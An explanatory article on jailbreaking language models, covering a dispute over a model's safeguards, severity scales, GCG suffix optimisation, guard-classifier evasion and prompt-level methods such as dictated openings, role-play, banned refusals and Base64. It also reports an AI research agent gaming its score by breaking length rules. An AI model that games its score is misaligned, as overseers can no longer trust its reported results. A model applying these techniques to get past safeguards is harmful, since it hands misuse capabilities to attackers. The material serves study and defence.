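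The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said in its first statement, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), that officials had given it only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

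Anthropic then found that many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that made Mythos 5 unusually dangerous. The post doesn't describe how Anthropic ran these tests, which matters because a model can find a flaw more easily if the prompt narrows down where to look.

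Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, also thought the government had overreacted. Anthropic had shown her the Amazon report, and she told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask, and that the model was meant to help with such questions.

The administration disagreed. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner had come forward with a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused". In the same post, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, Sacks complained that Anthropic had defended itself by saying the jailbreak wasn't serious. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic should have fixed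 the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

Anthropic accepted that Fable 5 had produced the outputs, but the two sides disagreed about what they meant. Anthropic compared them with what other models could produce. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, a small gap in the safeguards matters more when the model is more capable, because the next attacker may use the gap to get something worse. Whether the gap was isolated is partly a factual question, but the outputs in the Amazon report could not settle it.

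Anthropic's own rules made the case harder to judge. The company sets its guard classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this the safety margin. In a minor jailbreak, the attacker gets an answer that the classifiers would have blocked only out of caution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classified all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by June 30 as minor. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* described the safeguards more simply, as meant to block searches for vulnerabilities.

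In a later post, Anthropic listed what the classifiers should block. It classed finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find as a low-risk use, which supports its reading of most of the Amazon report. But it classed developing exploits as a high-risk use and said that it blocks automatic exploit generation. This makes the single exploit demonstration harder to describe as a matter of extra caution, even if weaker models could write the exploit too.

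Anthropic trained a new classifier and said it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. It also said researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access resumed the next day.

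A company has an obvious interest in how its own model is judged. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, writes from experience that AI labs listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of their findings and decide for themselves when to update safeguards. A developer has much less room to argue when its classifier labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

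### Grading severity

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, proposed a common scale for jailbreaks. The scale grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how wide its scope is and how easily someone can deploy it. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the scale to CVSS, which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10.

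Anthropic had published a draft scale of its own that summer, after working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It covers only cybersecurity and has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each several times more serious than the one below. The level comes from adding up scores on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences.
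- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, scores 0.

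The assessors can raise the resulting level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to block the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else could have would have been serious, but a jailbreak with the same output would rate CJS-0 today because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell.

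Severity on this scale therefore depends on what people can get elsewhere as well as on the model. If an online encyclopedia already gives away the novel's ending, the bookshop customer's jailbreak gains them nothing, even if it works on every book in the shop. An evasion attack's success doesn't depend on outside tools in this way, because a wrong label is still wrong when other classifiers make the same mistake.

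If Anthropic's tests were sound, the Amazon technique gave little or no capability gain and could have rated CJS-0. Using the scale would have let an independent laboratory check much of the argument by testing what weaker models can do with the same task. But the scale rests on the assumption that a bypass matters only for what it has already unlocked, which would have settled the policy question in Anthropic's favour. Someone who sees the bypass as a warning about the safeguards could reasonably reject that assumption.

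The baseline also falls whenever a developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading model with freely downloadable parameters produced a violation on 44% of 1,849 cyber misuse prompts, while every leading closed model stayed under 16%. If the open model's answers are good enough to use, an attacker gains little by getting the same answers from a closed model.

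### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that disputes like this reflect a wider problem in the field. Researchers made slow progress in a decade of work on small changes to images, even though that problem is artificially simple. Many of them now study language models, and the paper argues that the problems there are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate.

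Jailbreaks are hard to define because there is no set limit on the attacker's input and no agreed way to judge the output. Two researchers who attack the same image classifier with the same limit ε on changes to the image are working on the same problem, but two who try to jailbreak the same chatbot may disagree about which prompts are fair and which answers are harmful.

Jailbreaks are harder to defend against partly because adversarial training, the best defence for images, depends on having a good attack. Projected gradient descent works well on images because pixel values can change in small steps. Tokens are discrete, so a gradient only roughly indicates which replacement will help, and the attacker has to test many candidates. There is also no set limit on how much a jailbreak can change the input, so there is no well-defined worst case to train on.

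It is hard to measure how well a chatbot resists jailbreaks. When an automated attack fails, the chatbot may be robust or the attack may be poor, and people who write prompts by hand often succeed where programs don't. Companies also update their models and safeguards, so another researcher may not be able to repeat a test a few months later. The judges who decide whether an attack succeeded also make mistakes.

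Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work could bring little meaningful progress. Theirs is a position paper that relies mostly on the record on images and on comparing the problems. The slow progress on images supports some pessimism, but a developer may not need a solution in the researchers' sense. If a jailbreak that once cost under $300 now takes months of expert work, the developer has made misuse rarer without defining harm precisely or proving anything about all prompts.

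### Is a jailbreak just evasion of a refusal?

A simpler view is that a jailbreak is an evasion attack. On this view, a chatbot classifies each prompt as "answer" or "refuse" and then writes text accordingly. A jailbreak is a prompt that should be classified as "refuse" but is classified as "answer", a false negative like the watch seller's email. If this is right, jailbreaking is ordinary evasion with a very large budget, and what researchers have learned about classifiers should apply to jailbreaks too.

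The description is literally true of a guard classifier. Anthropic's classifiers sort requests into those to allow and those to block, with a safety margin that works like a low threshold in a spam filter. Some attacks target the classifier and the chatbot together. Many tests also treat the whole system as a classifier. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and part of the index tests whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques.

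But getting past a refusal isn't always enough for a successful jailbreak. In the rare-language attack that Nguyen and colleagues tested, many answers were just translations of the request back into English. In those cases, the attack had changed the label from "refuse" to "answer", but the attacker got nothing useful. This is why Oathout and colleagues recommend scoring the user's request separately from the model's response.

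Changing a prompt can also change its correct label. An altered photo of a cat is still a photo of a cat, but a reworded request may be a different request. If the customer changes "who is the murderer?" to "did reviewers think the ending was fair?", the chatbot should probably answer. Many questions fall between these two and reveal a little about the ending. Calling a jailbreak a misclassification assumes that someone has already decided which of them the chatbot should refuse.

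Conversations are even harder to fit into this view. The customer who rules out five suspects in turn may never send a message that the chatbot should have refused. A defender could instead classify the whole conversation after each message, but the label would then have to depend on what the chatbot has already revealed. Because the chatbot's answers are sampled randomly, two customers could send the same five messages and deserve different responses to the fifth.

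## Where do jailbreaks and evasion attacks overlap?

When an attacker rewords a request, it isn't always clear that the chatbot should still refuse. An attacker can avoid this uncertainty by leaving the request unchanged and adding text after it. For example, the bookshop customer could ask who the murderer is, then add a string of odd words and symbols. The chatbot should still refuse, so the correct output is known, as it is for an altered photo. The attacker can then search for added text that makes the chatbot answer, using methods adapted from research on images.

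### Optimised suffixes

Researchers call the added text an adversarial suffix. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method for finding one, greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG). GCG requires white-box access to at least one language model.

The search needs a loss to minimise. A chatbot could word a forbidden answer in countless ways, so aiming for one exact text would be needlessly hard. Zou and colleagues aimed only for the opening, an agreeing phrase that repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is the name of the murderer". The model generates each token from the text so far, so an answer that starts this way will probably go on to give the name. Let z be the suffix and t₁, …, tₖ the tokens of the opening. With s for the system prompt and q for the request, as before, the attacker's task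 is to

choose z that minimises L(z) = −Σᵢ log Pr(tᵢ | s, q, z, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

The loss is 6.9 if the model gives the whole opening a probability of 1 in 1,000, and 0.7 if the probability is one half. The opening repeats the request because a suffix that only made "Sure" likely might do so by changing the subject, for example to a request for a joke.

Minimising this loss is harder than attacking an image, because each change to the suffix has to replace a whole token instead of adjusting it slightly. Trying every replacement would take too much compute, since 20 suffix tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000 give two million ways to replace a single token.

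GCG uses the gradient to shortlist changes to the suffix, then tests some of them by running the model. In the main experiments, it shortlisted the 256 most promising replacements for each of the 20 positions in the suffix, picked 512 of these swaps at random, ran the model on each and kept the best. It repeated this 500 times, so one suffix took about 256,000 test runs, whereas the fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient calculation.

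Earlier searches had mostly failed. A month before, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues had tried two of them on Vicuna, an open chatbot model with some safety training (*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, 2023). The better one made Vicuna produce a chosen toxic phrase 8% of the time. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, they tested the attacks on a small model, GPT-2, using cases they had already solved by brute-force search. The better attack solved 11.1% of these cases, and 30.6% with ten times as many tokens. The attacks were therefore too weak for their failure on Vicuna to be evidence of robustness, and Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would succeed.

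GCG found a working suffix for 99 of 100 harmful requests on the smaller version of Vicuna and 56 of 100 on Llama-2-Chat, a model from Meta. Zou and colleagues also produced a universal jailbreak by optimising a single suffix on the summed losses of 25 requests. On 100 new requests, it worked 98% of the time on Vicuna and 84% on Llama-2-Chat.

### Transfer to closed models

The suffixes also worked on commercial models whose parameters Zou and colleagues could not see. They optimised the suffixes on open models, Vicuna and in some cases Guanaco, then tried them on the commercial models with 388 requests. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded with no suffix, one suffix, and at least one of four suffixes.

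| Target model | No suffix | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The PaLM-2 figures are not quite comparable with the others, because Zou and colleagues sampled eight answers for each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful. They suggested that the attack did so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. This explanation fits the image results of Mądry and colleagues, whose transferred attacks worked much better when the substitute had the same kind of training as the target. Optimising the suffix for too long reduced transfer, apparently because the suffix became too specialised to the open models.

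Later studies found transfer less dependable. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, found that suffixes transferred inconsistently across 13 open models. *TAO-Attack* (2026) improved the search and reached 82% success on GPT-3.5 Turbo with a suffix optimised on Vicuna, but its success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models stayed low. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, used GCG for indirect prompt injection and found that text optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. *SALSA* (November 2026), which trains a generator on suffixes found on open models, still used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o as its closed targets. So most of the evidence for transfer to closed models comes from older models.

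*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) examined models' internal activity to see why some suffixes work so widely. It used the refusal direction, a pattern in that activity associated with refusing. A suffix was more likely to transfer when the plain request activated this pattern only weakly and when the suffix pushed the activity strongly away from it. The size of the shift in other directions also mattered. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix would carry over from one to the other.

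*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) examined the last few tokens before the answer begins, which are part of the chat format. A GCG suffix dominates the information flowing into these tokens, and more universal suffixes dominate it more strongly. Suppressing this effect at least halved the attack's success and barely affected the model's usefulness. This defense requires white-box access, which a model's developer has.

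### Filters for improbable text

Many GCG suffixes look like gibberish, and a filter can catch them by measuring how improbable the text is. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of n tokens x₁, …, xₙ, a language model's perplexity is

exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log Pr(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

*Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) measured a median perplexity of 29,885 for GCG suffixes, which means that each token in a typical suffix was, on average, about as hard for the model to predict as a random draw from 30,000 equally likely tokens.

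A customer could lower the prompt's average perplexity by putting a long, ordinary paragraph before the suffix. To catch this, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) also tested a filter that scores the prompt in windows of ten tokens, so one high-perplexity window is enough to trigger it. GCG had trouble finding suffixes that both worked and had low perplexity. When the attacker added perplexity to the loss, the suffixes almost always got past the whole-prompt filter, but less reliably past the windowed one.

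These filters can also block harmless messages. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. A bookshop can probably accept a filter that blocks some of these, but a coding assistant can't.

Attackers can also search for fluent suffixes from the start. Those in *Logit-Gap Steering* had a median perplexity of 23, and a filter tuned to catch GCG missed them. Attacker models that write readable prompts avoid the problem of high perplexity altogether. Screening the models' answers worked much better than filtering prompts by perplexity. When *Logit-Gap Steering* used the guard classifier Llama Guard 3 to do this, GCG's success rate fell from 64.7% to 8.5% and that of the fluent suffixes fell from 76.9% to 17.5%.

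*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) proposes a limit on perplexity as a counterpart to the perturbation budget, ε. It measures perplexity by counting how often words occur together, so that researchers can compare attacks on different models under the same limit. Unlike ε, though, a limit on perplexity doesn't determine the correct output, because "Who is the murderer?" and "Who is the author?" are both fluent but have different answers.

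### Adversarial images that jailbreak chatbots

Many chatbots now accept images as well as text. In the open models that Carlini and colleagues attacked, one network turns the image into lists of numbers, and another converts these into the form the language model uses for tokens. The language model then processes the image much like a stretch of text. But the converted numbers don't have to match any real token, and they change smoothly as the pixels change, so an attacker can follow the gradient from the chatbot's first words back to the pixels.

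Image inputs make ordinary projected gradient descent possible again, because an attacker can change pixels by small amounts. Carlini and colleagues started from images of random noise and adjusted the pixels until the model was likely to begin its answer with a chosen toxic phrase. They succeeded every time on all the models they tried, within 500 steps. One of these models, Mini GPT-4, uses Vicuna as its language model, which had mostly withstood their text attacks with the same safety training.

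The classic setting limits how much the pixels can change, but Carlini and colleagues set no meaningful limit, since a user who uploads an image to jailbreak a chatbot doesn't need it to look like anything. A limit makes more sense if a third party hides the attack in a picture that someone else will upload.

A single image can also be a universal jailbreak, one that works for many harmful requests. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) studied such images. They have been much harder to transfer between models than text suffixes. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested more than 40 models and found only partial transfer, and only between models that had started from identical parameters. One suggested explanation is that the search has so much freedom in changing an image that it ends up exploiting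 quirks of one model.

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) tries to restrict that freedom by randomly transforming the image during the search and penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The random transformations resemble expectation over transformation, the method used in attacks on cameras.

Multimodal chatbots are open to plain evasion too. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) looks for one pattern that makes a commercial model mistake any image for a target the attacker has chosen. The attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 23.7 percentage points higher than the best earlier universal method's. The attack can succeed without the model writing anything restricted. If the bookshop's chatbot identified books from photos of their covers, this attack could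 make it mistake a cookbook for a detective novel.

### Getting past a guard classifier

Fooling a guard classifier is evasion in the strict sense, but the attacker on a guarded chatbot also needs a useful answer. Let G be 1 if the guard allows the exchange and 0 if it blocks it. With J for the judge, as before, the task is to

choose a prompt p that maximises Pr[ G(p, a) = 1 and J(q, a) = 1 ]

The two conditions can conflict. Suppose the guard allows half of the customer's messages, and the chatbot, tested without the guard, names the murderer in reply to half of all the messages. If both halves contain the same messages, the customer succeeds half the time. If the guard allows only messages that are too vague to make the chatbot name the murderer, the customer always fails.

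The guard also gives the jailbreaker the same problem as the spammer selling watches. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attackers who change the form of a message to get it past a filter while preserving its meaning. The jailbreaker has to preserve that meaning for the chatbot, as the spammer does for the person who reads the email.

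A defender can design a guard that makes the two conditions conflict. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) describes a guard called LADE that reads the target model's probability distribution over the first token of its answer. The attacker has to make this distribution look harmless and still get a harmful answer from the same model. In a test on 50 harmful prompts with an optimised attack, LADE flagged 24 and missed 26. Another guard, WildGuard-7B, flagged 11, and the rest flagged at most one each.

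Zou and colleagues expected guards in general to fail, because attackers had beaten detectors for adversarial images by attacking the detector and the classifier together. Those attacks succeeded largely in tests where the attacker knew how the detector worked. If a company keeps its guard's parameters secret, the attacker has to rely on attacks that transfer from other models or on repeated queries, which the company may notice. A company that uses a freely downloadable guard gives up this advantage.

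Someone can also attack a guard without wanting any restricted content. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) studies inputs that make guards for text and images block harmless requests. These inputs are also evasion attacks, but they cause false positives instead of false negatives, and they harm the chatbot's ordinary users.

### Claudini

*Claudini* (2026) used an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's coding tool, to improve GCG-style attacks. The agent started with the code and results of 33 earlier methods and wrote new algorithms to search for suffixes, rather than writing suffixes itself. It worked for about a hundred rounds, testing each algorithm with a fixed amount of computing power and looking at the result before trying again.

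One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a downloadable guard model from OpenAI. The agent developed its algorithms using a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best algorithms from two separate runs got 75% and 80% of these past the guard, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier method.

*Claudini* calls this jailbreaking, but the guard only returns a verdict on each message, so by the definitions used here, 80% is the success rate of an evasion attack. That figure doesn't measure how often the same messages would also get a useful answer from a chatbot behind the guard.

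The other target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the data it reads. In this prompt injection test, the attacker had to make the model output the single word "Hacked" instead of doing a harmless task. The agents' best algorithm succeeded on all 50 tasks, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after extensive automatic tuning. The agents had developed their algorithms on smaller, unrelated models, with random strings of tokens as the goal. The algorithm carried over to the new target, but it still needed that model's gradients to find each suffix. For this reason, the researchers see limited potential for serious misuse.

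The agents mostly combined parts of published methods and adjusted the settings, and they did much worse when they started with only GCG. Late in one run, Claude began to game its score, for example by using longer suffixes than the rules allowed, which did not help on new requests. Even so, both Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 produced algorithms that reached 100% attack success on Meta-SecAlign-70B. *Claudini* treats the results as a lower bound on what research agents can do and argues that every new defence should have to withstand attacks developed this way.

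### Shared tools, different problems

The same kind of search can make a guard allow a message, make a chatbot agree to a forbidden request, or make an agent obey a stranger's instruction. The catalogue in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), which covers attacks from 932 papers, separates the tool from its use. It lists GCG under methods of generating attacks and separately records the suffixes GCG produces. This separation is useful partly because names in the literature are so inconsistent. GCG alone appears in 376 of the papers under 29 names.

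A defender who knows only that an attacker used GCG therefore can't tell which problem they have. If the suffix got past a guard, the defender can check the guard's verdicts against correct labels and retrain it on its mistakes, as with any classifier. If the suffix got an answer from the chatbot, a judge first has to decide whether that answer counts as a successful attack.

Most jailbreaks don't rely mainly on gradients, output probabilities or similar signals from a model. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists 34 jailbreak methods, and only nine do. The bookshop customer, for example, chats about the plot until the murderer's name comes out, without using a gradient.

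## How can a single message get past safety training?

A bookshop customer who can't calculate gradients has to find some other way to write a message that works. Suppose the shop's developer has trained the chatbot to refuse requests for a book's ending but hasn't added a guard classifier. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why a message might still get the chatbot to reveal the murderer's name.

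One reason a single message can get past safety training is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. An attacker can word a message so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless instruction or continuing the text implausibly. The other reason is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to read a request in a form that it never learned to refuse.

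Wei and colleagues tested these ideas in the first half of 2023 on GPT-4, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests, so the developers had already had a chance to train against them. They tried each request in 30 versions, including the plain one, with the temperature at zero, and labelled the answers by hand. An answer counted as a success if it addressed the request, even if it was inaccurate. The table gives the share of the 32 requests that succeeded.

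| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| Dictated opening | 22% | 0% |
| Banned refusals | 25% | 16% |
| Imposed style (no long words) | 22% | 25% |
| Base64 encoding | 34% | 38% |
| Sensitive words split into pieces | 34% | 59% |
| Vowels removed | 16% | 6% |
| Request for a Wikipedia article | 38% | 0% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

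Each request accounts for about 3 percentage points here, so small gaps between methods mean little. Wei and colleagues also tried the three best attacks, two of which combined several methods, on 317 requests that GPT-4 wrote. At least one of the three attacks succeeded on 96% of these requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude v1.3.

### Competing objectives

Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training itself. Their example is InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model on which GPT-4 was based. Its training looked for the model π that would

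maximise the average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] + γ × the average of log π(z)

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and r is the score from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. π₀ is the language model before this stage of training, z is ordinary text from pre-training, and β and γ are weights that the developer chooses. Refusing a forbidden request can earn a high score r. But the β term penalises answers that the earlier model would rarely have given, and the γ term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well.

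These terms can undermine a refusal. If we leave out the γ term and assume that training finds the best possible π, the new model's odds of refusing are the earlier model's odds multiplied by a factor that grows with the extra score for refusing. If that factor is 150 and the earlier model refused the plain question about the murderer 10% of the time, the trained model refuses it 94% of the time. If the answer already begins with "Of course! The murderer is", the earlier model would have refused perhaps once in 10,000 times, so with the same factor the trained model refuses only 1.5% of the time. Real training only approximates this ideal, but the same safety training can clearly be strong at the start of an answer and weak a few words later.

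A dictated opening exploits this directly. The customer tells the chatbot to start its reply with "Of course! The murderer is" and then answer the question. The instruction about the opening is harmless, and developers train models not to refuse harmless instructions. When Wei and colleagues changed the opening to "Hello!", which fits a refusal as well as an answer, the success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. The suffixes described earlier are optimised to produce the same kind of opening without asking for it.

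An attacker who runs a model on their own computer can write the opening of its answer, so the model has no chance to refuse first. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tried this in November 2026 on one of the strongest models with downloadable parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and with up to 99.4% when the researchers supplied the opening, using the same short text every time. This shows that the model's safety training has little effect on an answer that has already begun. It is weak evidence of how often Kimi would obey a user who tells it how to begin, because a customer in an ordinary chat window can't write the opening for it.

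The customer can also ban refusals by telling the chatbot not to apologise and not to use words such as "cannot" or "unfortunately". Following these rules makes the usual first words of a refusal less likely, which makes the words that begin an answer more likely. The method succeeded on a quarter of the requests with GPT-4. When Wei and colleagues reversed the rules to encourage apologies, it succeeded on none.

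Rules about style have a similar effect without mentioning refusals. If the customer asks for a reply with no long words, the chatbot can't easily produce the polite, professional refusal it learned in training. Asking for the answer in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, succeeded on 34% of requests with GPT-4 and 9% with Claude v1.3. Later studies have mostly tested such rules as parts of longer prompts, so it is hard to say how well they work alone on current models.

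Role-play combines several of these pressures. The customer might ask the chatbot to play a gossipy bookseller who gives away every ending, and to start each line with the bookseller's name. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) explains that such prompts draw on associations between certain characters and unfiltered speech. Detailed instructions for staying in character also make a refusal look like a failure to follow them. In a related method, the customer tells the chatbot that it is in a maintenance mode where its usual rules don't apply.

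A milder framing keeps the chatbot in its normal role and gives the request a respectable purpose. For example, the customer might say they are writing a study of detective fiction. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classifies "for research" and "for educational purposes" under competing objectives, because such phrases strengthen the case for being helpful.

Role-play was also an early example of a developer blocking one jailbreak method. The role-play prompt that succeeded on 75% of requests with GPT-4 and 97% with GPT-3.5 Turbo failed completely on Claude v1.3, as did every other role-play prompt in the experiment. But Claude v1.3 also refused a harmless request when it came with role-play, which suggests that Anthropic had trained it to reject the format more than the harmful content. Other methods still got Claude v1.3 to answer all 32 requests.

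Fixed role-play prompts now almost always fail on some models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) put 7,826 harmful requests into six fixed forms (role-play, Base64, letter ciphers, split words, a few example exchanges and a Wikipedia article) and sent them to Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. A message counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful. Of 46,956 messages, 80 (0.17%) succeeded on Opus 4.8 and 17 (0.04%) on Fable 5. These low rates may not be due to safety training alone. In Franco's other tests, Fable 5 returned no text on 44% of attempts, possibly because of a guard classifier.

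Other developers have left known jailbreaks unfixed. FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including cyberattacks and terrorism.

The first evidence that objectives compete inside a model was indirect. Wei and colleagues could not examine the commercial models' parameters, so they could only change a prompt and see whether its success rate moved as predicted. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and the underlying reasons as not well enough understood. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) offers more direct evidence. It switched off individual attention heads, which are components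 that move information between tokens, measured how often a jailbreak still worked, and used the results to distinguish "safety heads" from "continuation heads". This fits the idea that refusing and continuing compete, at least for the kind of jailbreak studied, which relies on text that invites a continuation.

### Mismatched generalisation

Base64 is a standard way to write any data using 64 ordinary characters, mostly letters and digits. Email programs use it for attachments, and the internet text in pre-training contains plenty of it, so a large model can learn to read it. But the bookshop's developer would probably have trained the chatbot to refuse using example questions in plain English. A customer could try to get around this training by encoding "Who is the murderer?" in Base64 and asking for an encoded reply.

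On GPT-4, the Base64 attack succeeded on 34% of requests when both the question and the answer were encoded, 9% when only the question was, and 6% when only the answer was. Encoding the answer helps because the model then has to write any refusal in an unfamiliar form too. Requiring an encoded answer is close to imposing a style, so even the clearest example of mismatched generalisation seems to involve some competition between objectives.

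GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer from this attack because it was less capable. It gave an unclear reply to 91% of the Base64 messages, mostly because it couldn't understand them. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models can have more weaknesses, since safety training may not cover every new ability. They argued that safeguards need to be about as capable as the model they protect. For example, a small guard classifier that can't read Base64 can't detect an encoded request for the murderer's name.

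Later results only partly fit this prediction. Xu and colleagues tested ciphers, translated requests and requests hidden in unfinished code on ten models. The table shows the attack success rates for five of the models, with their release years.

| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | o1-mini (2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | Qwen3-235B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphers | 9.5% | 0.5% | 42.5% | 15.5% | 50.0% |
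| Other languages | 68.5% | 2.0% | 17.0% | 13.0% | 28.0% |
| Code to complete | 49.5% | 33.0% | 40.0% | 28.0% | 80.0% |

Ciphers worked much better on Claude 3.7 Sonnet than on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, as Wei and colleagues would have expected. But they hardly ever worked on o1-mini, which is also more capable than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Xu and colleagues suggest that o1-mini benefits from being trained to reason about safety rules before it answers. By 2026, Base64 and letter ciphers were among the fixed forms that had almost stopped working on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, although both models are far more capable than anything available in 2023. So attacks don't necessarily succeed more often on more capable models if the developer extends safety training to match.

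Disguised text still works on other models. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models, including small open ones such as Llama-3-8B and Phi-4-14B. Ciphers, unusual characters and foreign languages sometimes worked on every model, while plain requests never worked on four of them.

An attacker can also use an encoding that the model never learned to read. *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, 2026) describes a technique that encrypts instructions so that they become readable only after decryption inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated area for running code. As chatbots gain such tools, developers have to consider what their models can decode with them as well as what they can read directly.

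Word substitution changes only the words in a request that look most suspicious. The bookshop customer could avoid "murderer" and ask who was responsible for what happened in the library, or write the word without vowels. This works if safety training has taught the model to react to particular words more than to what the customer wants.

Wei and colleagues automated one version by having GPT-4 identify the sensitive words, which the prompt then split into pieces for the target model to put back together. This succeeded on 34% of requests with GPT-4 and 59% with Claude v1.3, the highest rate of any single method on Claude. Removing every vowel succeeded much less often, perhaps because it makes the whole request harder to read. Franco also tested split words, among other fixed forms, on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, with almost no success.

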